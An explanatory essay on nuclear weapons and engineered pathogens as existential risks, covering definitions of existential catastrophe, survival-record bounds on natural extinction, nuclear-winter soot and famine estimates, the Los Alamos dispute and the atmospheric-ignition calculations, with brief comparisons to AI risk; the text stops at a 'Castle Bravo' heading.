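# Nuclear Weapons and Engineered Pathogens as Existential Risks, and as Comparisons for AI

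## What makes a danger existential?

Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens might each kill a large part of humanity, or all of it. The first atomic bombs exploded in 1945. An engineered pathogen is a disease-causing organism that people have deliberately altered or designed, and biologists have had tools for this since they learned to recombine DNA in the 1970s. Both dangers are now also used as comparisons for artificial intelligence (AI). *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review by ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins of what could wipe people out, describes a 2023 open letter in which many leading technologists listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Such comparisons need careful wording, because a nuclear war or a pandemic could be the worst event in history and still leave survivors.

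An existential catastrophe is an event that causes human extinction or permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. This definition follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who counted only premature extinction in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) that humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down.

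A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity but leaves recovery possible. One common threshold, which ScienceAlert quotes from a 2016 report by the Global Challenges Foundation, is the death of a tenth of the world's population. With eight billion people alive, that means 800 million deaths. The influenza of 1918, by comparison, killed between 1 and 5 per cent of the people then alive. *The Bioethicist Who Cried “Synthetic Biology”* (2017), a sceptical article on predictions of bioterrorism, considers an attack with a million victims. This would be by far the deadliest terrorist attack ever, but its toll would be only about 1/800 of the threshold.

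American law defines existential risk more narrowly than Bostrom does. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, codified in Title 6 of the U.S. Code, limits the term to human extinction. Under that definition, a permanent collapse of civilisation without extinction would count only as a global catastrophe.

### Killing 99 per cent, and killing everyone

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people with one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to believe the opposite. In a population of eight billion, the wars would kill 7.92 billion and 8 billion people. But the 80 million survivors of the first war could have descendants, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, while civilisation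 is only a few thousand years old. Bostrom, who quotes the passage, calculates that extinction would forfeit 10^16 lives, assuming a billion people alive at any one time for a billion years, each living about a century. That is more than a million times the death toll of the first war.

The comparison assumes that the survivors recover. GiveWell (2015), a charity evaluator, describes the view that humanity would eventually recover from anything short of extinction, so preventing extinction matters overwhelmingly more than preventing lesser disasters. It contrasts this view with the practice of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that worked on preventing both.

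The main reason to doubt that only extinction matters is the possibility of unrecoverable collapse, in which humanity loses much of its economic and technological capability and never regains it. Greaves sketches how this might follow an all-out nuclear war or a global pandemic, with a much smaller population living at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never re-emerging. Such a collapse is existential even though people survive it. The disaster that kills 99 per cent of people is therefore an existential catastrophe if the 80 million survivors and their descendants never rebuild. Otherwise it is a global catastrophe.

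Nobody alive at the time could be sure which of the two had happened. Greaves raises this difficulty with the example of a world dictatorship that looks permanent, and she tentatively favours a definition based on lost expected value, which can be applied without knowing how history turns out. Suppose, for illustration, that the survivors had a 10 per cent chance of never rebuilding. The expected loss would then be up to a tenth of the value of the whole future, which on Bostrom's figures far outweighs even 7.92 billion deaths. The 10 per cent is the weakest part of the argument. Bostrom thinks one might expect even a completely collapsed civilisation to be rebuilt eventually, and he asks anyone who claims otherwise to explain why it would not be.

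Not every moral theory gives this much weight to people who do not yet exist. Greaves notes that if the value of a history is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives, it follows easily that extinction is enormously bad. This is much less clear on "person-affecting" views, which roughly hold that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who give strong priority to preventing suffering may not think extinction is bad at all. A reader with such views may rank the two imagined disasters close together but still want a word for permanent tyranny or ruin. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite other critics, who object that talk of humanity's distant future distracts from catastrophes that marginalised and indigenous peoples are living through now.

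### Two thousand centuries of survival

Fossils of anatomically modern humans go back about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. Asteroids, eruptions and epidemics threatened people throughout that time, but none ended the species. This record limits how high the risk of extinction from natural hazards could plausibly be. If that risk were 1 per cent per century, the chance of surviving 2,000 centuries would be 0.99^2000, or about 1 in 500 million. At 0.1 per cent per century, it would be about 1 in 7. The record is therefore compatible with a risk of 0.1 per cent per century but makes 1 per cent very unlikely.

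Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) made the argument precise in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. They assumed a constant extinction rate μ per year, so that the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt), and asked how high μ could be before humanity's survival became too improbable to believe. A 10% chance of surviving 200,000 years corresponds to a μ of ln(10)/200,000, or about 1 in 87,000 per year. They also applied a much stricter standard, rejecting a rate only if it made the chance of survival lower than one in a million, which gives an upper bound of 1 in 14,000 per year. A longer survival record lowers the bound in proportion, as the annual probabilities below show.

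| Start of the record | Length | Ceiling if survival had a 1 in 10 chance | Ceiling if survival had a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils, Ethiopia | 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern human fossils, Morocco | 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

These are ceilings, and the true rate may be far lower. They cover every natural hazard, including any that nobody has identified. They also fit the other evidence that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected. The highest median estimate they found for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, and asteroids 5 kilometres or more across strike about once in 6 million years. Very large volcanic eruptions are more frequent, recurring every 17,000 years by one recent estimate, but they need not kill everyone.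 Archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived both before and after the most severe eruption of the past two million years, which happened 74,000 years ago.

Survivorship could bias this calculation. Only a species that has lasted long enough to date its own fossils can make it, so every species that does will find that it has survived, however dangerous its world. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled the problem by adding a second random event, the moment at which a species becomes able to study its own past, and considering only histories in which that moment comes before extinction. They found that the bias is small. In a very dangerous world, the few species that reach that moment must reach it early, so they look back on a short record. If extinction typically came after 1,000 years and observers normally took a million years to emerge, those that emerged before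 extinction would do so after about 1,000 years, whereas humans look back on 200,000 years. In the simplest version of the model, the correction always less than doubles the ceiling.

The reply fails in one case, where a species needs a fixed period of nearly 200,000 years to produce observers. Every observer would then see a long record and could infer nothing from it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a fixed timetable implausible because modern human behaviour arrived unevenly. Evidence of art and advanced tools appears in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but a widespread transition in Europe and western Asia came only about 45,000 years ago. This evidence is only suggestive, since it comes from a single species, but there is even less evidence for a fixed timetable.

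The calculation also assumes that natural hazards are no worse now than they were for earlier humans. The risk researcher Seth Baum, cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, cautions that it leaves out the fragility of modern civilisation. Air travel can spread a new disease, and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues concede this, but calculate that for a natural disease to carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction per year, modern conditions would have to have multiplied the natural risk by at least 14, or by 870 using their most optimistic upper limit on that risk. Most of the danger would then be human-made.

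The record also bounds only the risk of extinction. Humanity had no civilisation to lose for nearly all of those 2,000 centuries, so its long survival is no evidence that a lost civilisation would recover.

### Dangers with no long record

Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. With t = 81, the same formula gives a ceiling of about 1 in 35 a year under the 1-in-10 standard. That ceiling is not reassuring, because a danger of that size would very probably end humanity within a century. Even if nuclear weapons carried a 50 per cent chance of extinction per century, humanity would have had a 57 per cent chance of reaching 2026. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a policy brief from an Oxford research centre, describes the atomic bomb as the first technology that made it possible to destroy most or all of the world's population. The survival record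 for that kind of danger therefore starts in 1945 and excludes the 2,000 centuries before it.

Engineered organisms have an even shorter record, and it is weaker evidence about future risk because a newly designed organism may not resemble anything people have already survived. Past survival is better evidence about asteroids, because those of the coming century belong to the same population as those of the past.

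A short record is equally compatible with a negligible risk and a large one, so the case that either danger could be existential must rest on how the catastrophe would unfold. Figures such as the philosopher Toby Ord's one in six for existential catastrophe in the coming century are judgements, not observed frequencies. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues nonetheless conclude that human-made extinction risks are probably greater than natural ones. Their calculation starts from President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 were between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious upper limit for the yearly risk from natural causes.

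The calculation is weaker than it looks, because Kennedy was guessing, the one in a thousand is an assumption, and 1962 was an exceptional year. Averaging that year's 1 in 3,000 risk over the 81 years since 1945, and treating the other years as safe, gives about 1 in 240,000 a year, which is below the 1 in 87,000 ceiling. The other years were not safe, but nobody has measured the numbers the comparison depends on.

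A known unknown is a question we can state but not yet answer, such as how harmful an organism that could be built would be or, in Bostrom's example, whether a hungry lion lives in a dark cave. An unknown unknown is a danger nobody has yet thought to ask about, as the atomic bomb was in 1850. Humanity's survival over 2,000 centuries limits how high the risk from unknown natural dangers can be, but there is no such limit for unknown dangers that people might create.

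### What people can do unaided

People created both dangers through unaided human capability, meaning what they can do with science, industry and ordinary computers, but without AI systems that do or guide the research. This capability is a baseline for measuring what AI adds, and some writers also use it to argue about what AI might achieve. The baseline is easy to establish for nuclear weapons, because the physicists and engineers of the 1940s had no AI.

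ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins list the acceleration of sciences such as bioscience among the ways AI could lead to global catastrophe. Measuring AI's contribution to biology requires a baseline without AI, but biologists already use AI tools in ordinary research, so what a laboratory can do in 2026 is partly due to AI. Using today's laboratory as the baseline will therefore understate what AI contributes. A baseline that excludes every AI tool will become less realistic, because fewer and fewer biologists work without them.

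## How could a nuclear war harm people far from the explosions?

A large nuclear war could kill people in countries where no bomb fell, mostly through hunger. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would block sunlight and cool the ground for years. Scientists call this nuclear winter. They largely agree that enough soot at that height would ruin harvests around the world, but they disagree about how much soot a war would put there.

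### Arsenals and direct effects

The nuclear-armed states had about 12,500 weapons in 2023, down from 65,000 in 1985, according to *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review by a National Academies committee of scientists that the US Congress ordered. The committee puts China's arsenal at 500 weapons, France's at 290, Britain's at 225, Pakistan's at 170, India's at 160 and North Korea's at 50. The United States and Russia own nearly all the rest. Until 4 February 2026, the New START treaty limited each of them to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, meaning long-range warheads ready for use. The National Academies note that the treaty never covered weapons in reserve or shorter-range ones.

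When a nuclear weapon explodes in the lower atmosphere, about 50 per cent of its energy becomes blast, 35 per cent heat and 15 per cent nuclear radiation. A weapon's yield is the weight of TNT that would release the same energy. A 20-kiloton weapon, similar to the bombs of 1945, can do heavy blast damage to buildings within 0.76 kilometres if it explodes at the height that maximises this distance. A 1-megaton weapon is 50 times as powerful but does the same damage only within 2.8 kilometres, because the radius grows with the cube root of the yield. Heat reaches farther, and the flash from a large weapon can burn skin 19 kilometres away.

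Radioactive fallout can also harm people far from the explosions. An explosion near the ground lifts soil and rubble into its cloud. The larger radioactive particles land within a day, while finer ones stay up longer and spread around the world. Congress did not include fallout in the committee's task, so the report covers only part of the harm a nuclear war would do.

### How a city burns

Both heat and blast start fires. The flash ignites exposed material over a wide area. The blast wave arrives moments later and can blow out flames, but it also starts new fires by breaking gas lines and damaging equipment. Collapsing buildings may bury wood and furniture under concrete. One older estimate in the National Academies report is that rubble could reduce the initial fires by 30 to 40 per cent in some cases. Firefighters would be little help. In Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the bombs destroyed most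 of their equipment, and the surviving crews could not get near the flames.

Separate fires sometimes merge into a firestorm, whose rising column of hot air draws in wind from every side and carries smoke high. A firestorm burns nearly everything within its area. Allied incendiary bombs started one in Hamburg in July 1943. The fires were widespread within half an hour, peaked two to three hours after the raid and sent smoke to an estimated 9 to 12 kilometres. In a conflagration, wind pushes a moving front of fire across the city. Researchers long assumed that smoke from conflagrations stayed lower, but wildfires of this kind have since put smoke into the stratosphere.

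Rodden and colleagues studied the fires of the Second World War and in 1965 listed four conditions for a firestorm: at least 39 kilograms of combustible material per square metre, half the buildings alight at once, wind below 3.6 metres per second, and a burning area of more than 1.3 square kilometres. They took the fuel threshold from their estimate for Hiroshima. A 1991 survey estimated 14 to 21 kilograms per square metre for American cities as a whole, though city centres hold far more. Nagasaki had less fuel within reach than Hiroshima, as well as firebreaks and hills that blocked the flash, and its fire covered about a quarter of the area that Hiroshima's did. The committee considers it unlikely that every explosion would start a mass fire, though climate researchers have usually assumed this.

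### Calculating the soot

The amount of soot that reaches the upper atmosphere is a product of five factors:

S = A × F × b × e × h

Here A is the area burned, F the fuel per unit of area, b the fraction of the fuel that burns, e the soot produced per unit of fuel burned, and h the fraction of the soot that rises high enough to last. The National Academies committee uses the first four to compare published studies. Because the factors multiply, halving any one halves the estimated amount of lasting soot.

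*Nuclear Winter*, the 1983 paper that introduced the term, estimated how much soot a nuclear war would produce. Scientists call it TTAPS after its authors, Turco, Toon, Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan. It assumed that suburban fires would spread over 230,000 square kilometres holding 30 kilograms of fuel per square metre, or 6,900 million tonnes in all. Half of this fuel would burn, and 3.4 per cent of the burned weight would become smoke. Soot, the black carbon that absorbs sunlight, would make up 30 per cent of the smoke, or 35 million tonnes. Fires in city centres and long-burning stores of oil and gas would bring the urban total to about 46 million tonnes. About 3.5 million tonnes of that, or 8 per cent, would reach the stratosphere, the stable layer of air above the weather.

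The fraction burned is uncertain even for this one paper. Elsewhere, the committee's report cites a later review that gives the TTAPS urban figure as 19 per cent. If 19 per cent of the suburban fuel burned instead of 50 per cent, the 35 million tonnes would fall to 13 million.

TTAPS entered its estimates of smoke and dust into a climate model that treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column, with no winds to move heat from the oceans to the land. For wars of several thousand megatons, land temperatures in the model fell to between −15°C and −25°C. The historian Andrew Ross recounts in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025) that large government-funded studies later in the 1980s softened the most extreme of these predictions but still found that a superpower war would cause catastrophic cooling.

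Arsenals have shrunk since then, and much of the recent argument concerns a war between India and Pakistan. Suppose that 100 weapons each start a fire the size of Hiroshima's, 11.65 square kilometres, and that all the fuel burns. One published value for the fuel is Hiroshima's 39 kilograms per square metre. Toon and colleagues (2007) instead estimated fuel from population, at 11 tonnes per person, which comes to 220 kilograms per square metre at an illustrative density of 20,000 people per square kilometre. Toon and colleagues (2019) used 20 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel, whereas a 2023 compilation of tests on burning structures recommends 7.68 grams. The 2007 study assumed that 80 per cent of the soot would stay aloft and rain would remove the rest, whereas the TTAPS figures imply that 8 per cent would stay aloft. The amounts below are in millions of tonnes.

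| Fuel per square metre | Soot per kilogram burned | Soot produced | If 80% rises high enough | If 8% does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 kg | 7.68 g | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| 39 kg | 20 g | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| 220 kg | 7.68 g | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| 220 kg | 20 g | 5.1 | 4.1 | 0.41 |

The largest result is nearly 150 times the smallest, although the number of weapons and the area burned are the same throughout. Changing the fuel alone multiplies the soot by 5.6. A fire with more fuel also burns hotter and lifts its smoke higher, so the bottom-right and top-middle cells are less likely combinations than the two extremes.

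Better measurements could narrow this range. A 2021 study of Washington, DC, found between 3.2 and 37.9 tonnes of fuel per person depending on land use, so a single average may be badly wrong for any particular target. Soot factors also vary widely with the material. Forest fires yield about 0.5 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel, while samples of burning oil after the Deepwater Horizon spill showed 39 to 53 grams. The 20 grams that Toon and colleagues used is more than 2.6 times the figure for structures, and would be easier to defend for a district of refineries and fuel depots than for one of houses.

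### Above the weather

Soot in the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, usually lasts about a week before rain washes it out. The stratosphere, the layer above, has almost no rain, so particles stay there for one to several years. The boundary between the two layers is about 7 kilometres up at the poles and more than twice as high at the equator, so a fire that could send smoke into the stratosphere over Russia might not do so over southern India.

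Sunlight can lift smoke across the boundary even if the fire's own updraught does not. Soot absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which rises and carries the soot with it. Researchers observed this after the Australian wildfires of 2019–20, when one body of smoke rose from 14 to 30 kilometres between January and March 2020. Water vapour condensing inside a plume also releases heat, which can push the top of the plume up by several kilometres, according to the National Academies. The same water can wash soot out as the plume rises, but nobody has measured how much it would remove above a burning city.

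Wildfires show why the height matters. They emit an estimated 1.9 to 3.9 million tonnes of black carbon a year, roughly as much as the India–Pakistan war in the calculation above. They don't cause a nuclear winter, because the emissions are spread over the year and most of the soot stays low enough for rain to remove it.

Once soot is in the stratosphere, the physics is better understood. Sunlight at the surface drops immediately, and land cools quickly. Rainfall patterns change within 10 to 14 days. Oceans respond more slowly and could stay cold for decades after the soot has gone. The soot also heats the stratosphere and, together with nitrogen oxides from the explosions, destroys ozone, so more ultraviolet light reaches the surface. The darkening levels off when the soot is very thick, so thirty times as much soot would not cause thirty times as much cooling.

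In *Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (2019), Coupe and colleagues modelled the largest case, with 150 million tonnes of soot in the upper atmosphere. They compared their results with a 2007 simulation by Robock and colleagues, in which the world cooled by 7°C to 8°C on average and was still 4°C colder after a decade. By comparison, the planet was about 5°C colder at the depth of the last ice age. The 2019 model had 66 atmospheric layers instead of 23, and its soot particles could grow and fall out, while those in the 2007 model stayed the same size. In the newer model, the soot cleared faster but the world cooled even more in the first few years. Both models produced summer temperatures below freezing over much of the Northern Hemisphere.

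Both teams assumed 150 million tonnes, so the agreement between their models is good evidence about what that amount would do but no evidence that a war would produce it.

### From cooling to famine

Crops fail well before the cold reaches ice-age levels. A cooler year has a shorter growing season and frosts at the wrong time, and plants also get less light and rain. In *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production* (2022), Xia and colleagues ran a climate model with six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 million tonnes. They used the resulting weather in models of fisheries and four major crops (maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat), then calculated how many people each country could feed once its stores had run out.

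With 5 million tonnes of soot, calories from the crops fell by about 7 per cent on average over the first five years. The fall reached 50 per cent with 47 million tonnes, and about 90 per cent in the third and fourth years with 150 million tonnes. The number of people left without food by the end of the second year rose steeply with the amount of soot.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Warheads and yield | Direct deaths (millions) | People without food (millions) | Share of population |
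|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 × 15 kt | 27 | 255 | 4% |
| 16 | 250 × 15 kt | 52 | 926 | 14% |
| 27 | 250 × 50 kt | 97 | 1,426 | 21% |
| 37 | 250 × 100 kt | 127 | 2,081 | 31% |
| 47 | 500 × 100 kt | 164 | 2,512 | 37% |
| 150 | 4,400 × 100 kt | 360 | 5,341 | 80% |

The first five rows represent wars between India and Pakistan, and the last a war between the United States and Russia. The shares are of the 6.7 billion people in the 2010 data that Xia and colleagues used. In every row, famine threatens many more people than the explosions kill. The number threatened by famine reaches a tenth of humanity, the threshold for a global catastrophe, somewhere between 5 and 16 million tonnes of soot. Even in the last row, more than a billion people would still have food, but this doesn't settle whether anyone would survive the worst case.

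A 7 per cent fall in harvests need not starve anyone if countries share what they have. The 255 million in the first row go hungry because Xia and colleagues assumed that international trade in food stops, so countries that depend on imports cannot replace them. They also assumed that each country gives people half of the crops it now feeds to livestock, and that it feeds as many people as possible on a minimal ration and gives the rest nothing. Continued trade would lower the toll, as would switching to hardier crops, which they did not model. They also left out factors that would raise it, including damage from ultraviolet light and shortages of fuel and fertiliser. The figures depend on one set of assumptions about how people would behave, and nobody has seen how governments behave after a nuclear war.

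### The Los Alamos dispute

In *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2018), Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, challenged earlier assumptions about how much soot from the fires would reach the stratosphere. They used the established scenario in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton weapons. Earlier researchers had started their climate models with 5 million tonnes of soot already at high altitude. The Los Alamos group first simulated the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rise of the smoke. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but most of it stayed below 12 kilometres, where weather would soon remove it. None of the simulations led to a nuclear winter.

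They also ran their climate model with the original 5 million tonnes of soot in the upper troposphere, and it produced about as much cooling as the earlier models had. The two sides therefore agree on how soot at that height would affect the climate, but disagree about how it would get there.

One of the Los Alamos group's assumptions favoured a nuclear winter: that all the carbon in the burned fuel became soot. The National Academies committee treats this as 1,000 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel, 50 times the factor that Toon and colleagues used. The committee concludes that with measured soot factors, the effect on the global climate would have been negligible.

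The amount of fuel favoured the opposite result. If each kilogram of fuel produced 1,000 grams of soot, 100 fires could produce 3.7 million tonnes of soot by burning only 37,000 tonnes of fuel each. By Rodden's estimate, the area of Hiroshima's firestorm held about 450,000 tonnes of fuel. Even if carbon made up only half the fuel's weight, each simulated fire burned about a sixth of what was available in Hiroshima.

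In a comment published in 2019, Robock, Toon and Bardeen objected mainly that Los Alamos had modelled its target on a suburban part of Atlanta, which holds far less combustible material than a crowded city centre in India or Pakistan. The simulation also covered only 40 minutes, while real firestorms have burned for hours. Reisner and colleagues replied with simulations using denser fuel and maintained their conclusion.

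Work at Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, suggests that both sides could be right about different cities. Wagman and colleagues (2020) found negligible effects on the climate when smoke rose only 2 to 4 kilometres. When they modelled more intense fires, more smoke reached the upper troposphere and the effects grew. The Los Alamos result is therefore good evidence that 100 suburban fires would not cause a nuclear winter. It is much weaker evidence about 100 fires in dense city centres, because no one has surveyed the fuel there well enough to know how the fires would burn.

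### How many cities would burn?

The choice of targets can matter as much as the physics of fire. The National Academies committee proposed four scenarios as common starting points for future modelling. Each yield below is the combined yield of the individual weapons, and urban areas are those with more than 100,000 people.

| Scenario | Warheads | In or next to urban areas | Total yield |
|---|---|---|---|
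| United States and Russia | 2,000 | 400 | 815 megatons |
| United States and China | 400 | 180 | 154 megatons |
| India and Pakistan | 150 | 20 | 3 megatons |
| A single demonstration | 1 | 0 | 0.02 megatons |

These wars are much smaller than the ones researchers imagined during the Cold War. A 1985 study by the National Research Council, part of the same organisation, considered 25,100 weapons totalling up to 8,500 megatons. The new scenarios are also smaller than those behind the famine estimates. The largest estimate, 5.3 billion people without food, is for a war with 4,400 warheads, more than twice the committee's maximum. The estimate of 2.1 billion is for a war between India and Pakistan with 250 warheads of 100 kilotons each, or three-quarters of the weapons the two countries are thought to have.

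The committee assumed that governments would aim mainly at military targets, most of them outside cities. In its India–Pakistan scenario, only 20 of the 150 weapons explode in or near urban areas. With 20 fires instead of 100, the earlier calculation gives at most about 1 million tonnes of soot instead of 5.1 million, not counting fires in the countryside. The other 130 explosions would burn some forest, farmland and military stores, but these places usually hold less fuel than cities.

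In choosing its warhead numbers, the committee assumed that a country would use about half of its available weapons. Some would be in maintenance or reserve, enemy attacks or defences would destroy others, and leaders might escalate in stages and stop early. For the war between the United States and Russia, the committee took half of the deployed strategic warheads and added 500 shorter-range ones. The total was 2,000, about a sixth of all the nuclear weapons in the world. The committee did not estimate the probability of any scenario, and it warned that the true numbers could be less than half or more than double its own.

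A government under attack may not keep to a plan that spares cities, and some military targets are inside them. The scenarios therefore show only that a war could produce far less soot than the famine studies assumed.

The committee ran no models of its own and gave no temperature or death toll for any scenario. It explains in its National Academies summary that such figures would be hard to trust because each step, from the explosions to the harvests, adds uncertainty. For example, if each of the five factors in the soot formula could be half or twice its best estimate, their product could be 32 times too low or too high. Errors will often partly cancel, but the cooling and the harvests still have to be calculated from that uncertain product.

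Scientists understand some steps better than others. The National Academies committee considers climate simulations relatively robust, but it has much less confidence in predictions of how leaders would use the weapons, how cities would burn, and how ecosystems and societies would respond. The committee recommends that research groups run different models on identical inputs, as climate scientists already do for global warming, so that they can trace disagreements to particular steps.

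Given this uncertainty, the outcome could be either worse or milder than estimated, but some claims are more secure than others. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, committee members said at the report's launch that only the larger wars would be likely to put enough particles into the stratosphere to affect the whole world. For smaller wars, they said, whether this happens depends on the context.

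### The scientists' employers

Most of the researchers who predict severe cooling work at universities or civilian agencies. Many of their critics work at laboratories of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons. Ross argues that this is no coincidence. If burning an enemy's cities would starve the attacker's own population, even a perfectly successful first strike would be suicidal, which Robock and Toon call "self-assured destruction". Ross thinks the weapons laboratories benefit from a strategy that keeps a first strike credible, and so have a reason to play down the climatic effects.

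Scientists have disagreed about nuclear winter since the theory first appeared. In the 1980s the astrophysicist Carl Sagan, who co-wrote the TTAPS paper, argued that nuclear winter made a first strike irrational. Edward Teller, a physicist at Livermore and an advocate of American nuclear superiority, called him a "propagandizer". Teller did not deny that the climate might cool, but he argued that the uncertainties were too great for anyone to know. Ross says the weapons laboratories still emphasize uncertainty today, and complains that their scientists do not collaborate with the civilian researchers who have worked on the problem for decades.

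Ross accepts that many of the uncertainties are real, and he does not claim that the critics are always wrong. He also says that neither side has been politically neutral, since the first nuclear winter researchers wanted to warn the public about nuclear war.

Some of the evidence fits his account poorly. The Los Alamos group chose a soot factor far higher than its opponents', which would tend to raise its estimate of the danger. Livermore scientists found that intense fires could affect the climate. Frankel and colleagues, in a 2015 report for the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which does much of its work for the American military, concluded that people have tended to underestimate the physical consequences of nuclear war. The NNSA also paid for the committee's review, as the National Academies disclose, but the committee's finding that civilian researchers used high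 soot factors rests on published measurements that anyone can check.

Institutional interests may well explain why one group simulates a suburb and another a crowded city, but they are not evidence of which is the better model of a likely target. Settling that would take surveys of real cities and fire models that both groups accept, and the laboratories have far more money and computing power for this work than the universities do.

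In December 2024 the United Nations General Assembly voted to set up a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, due to report in 2027. According to Ross, the report will be the first UN study of the environmental effects since 1988. The panel's mandate covers physical effects and social consequences from the local to the planetary scale, which is broad enough to include the fallout that Congress excluded. China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote for the panel, and the United States abstained.

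## Could nuclear weapons kill everyone?

Nuclear weapons could conceivably kill everyone in two ways. A single explosion could start a reaction that spread through the whole atmosphere, but this is almost certainly physically impossible. A nuclear war could also do so much damage that everyone eventually died. Nobody has ruled this out, although even a war that killed billions would probably leave survivors.

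### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 about eight physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what the bomb would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy if they collide hard enough to fuse. Teller worried that the explosion would fuse some of these nuclei, and that the energy released would heat more air and spread the reaction around the world.

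J. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became director of the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, went to consult Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, about whether a bomb could set the atmosphere on fire. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that Compton later recalled both men wanting more experiments to be sure. Meanwhile, the physicist Hans Bethe calculated how easily two nitrogen nuclei could fuse and found that such a fire was extremely unlikely. This was probably the first calculation of whether a technology could cause human extinction.

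Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a secret report in 1946, a year after the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion. A nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. Fusion gives its energy to fast-moving nuclei, which pass some of it to electrons. The electrons give off X-rays when they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy escapes and the hot region cools.

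Konopinski and his co-authors called the ratio of energy lost to energy gained the "safety factor". The fire would die out as long as this ratio stayed above 1. Nobody had measured how often nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that every sufficiently energetic collision between nitrogen nuclei caused fusion, and every fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts, the most that any likely reaction could pass on to the surrounding air. Even with these assumptions, the calculated losses were always greater than the gains.

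### How wide was the margin?

The safety factor was in the thousands at lower temperatures, but it fell as the air got hotter, to 1.6 at about 116 billion degrees. No bomb could heat enough air to that temperature. The fast nuclei from fusion travel about 57 metres through air, so a smaller hot region would lose them, and their energy, to the cold air outside. Heating just the nuclei in a sphere of that radius to 116 billion degrees would take more than 20,000 megatons, about a million times the energy of the Trinity bomb, even if none of the bomb's energy went anywhere else. In air that hot, electrons would also lose energy by colliding with light, which would raise the safety factor above 1.6.

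Bethe (1946) gave the public a different argument, based on the stars, when people worried that the US Navy's planned underwater tests would ignite the sea. A bomb contains a lot of inert material that absorbs heat, so the air or water around it reaches only about 1 million degrees. The centre of an ordinary star is about 20 million degrees and contains the same common elements as air and water. Even there, the reaction between hydrogen and carbon would take several million years (about 10^14 seconds) to use up the carbon, while an explosion has to finish in a fraction of a second. Stars can keep such slow reactions going because their radiation takes a very long time to escape, whereas a small volume of hot air or water cools almost at once.

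Later evidence supported the physicists. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how often nuclei such as nitrogen fuse, and the rate was lower than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever, without igniting the atmosphere. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, two physicists at Livermore, calculated that igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the oceans contain.

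Bethe said he had been completely certain before the 1945 test that it would not ignite the atmosphere. In a 1991 interview, reported in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he called the idea "absolute nonsense". Wiescher and Langanke argue that nobody could call ignition impossible without measurements of the fusion rate. Bethe's position is stronger, because the missing measurements mattered less than they seem to. He explained in his 1946 article that even if the nuclei reacted as strongly as quantum mechanics allows, the result would still be many powers of ten short of a chain reaction. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were more cautious. They ended their report by asking for further work, because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. They also warned that a reaction that died out after a few hundred metres might still cause a worldwide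 catastrophe through its shock and radioactivity.

Precise figures for the odds have circulated since 1959, when the writer Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton. Horgan gives her version as slightly less than one in three million, while other accounts give three in a million, which is about nine times as high. Bethe said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was no chance at all. The 1946 report supports neither figure. A safety factor compares two rates of energy flow, and no one can convert it into a probability without estimating how likely the physicists were to be wrong.

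### Castle Bravo

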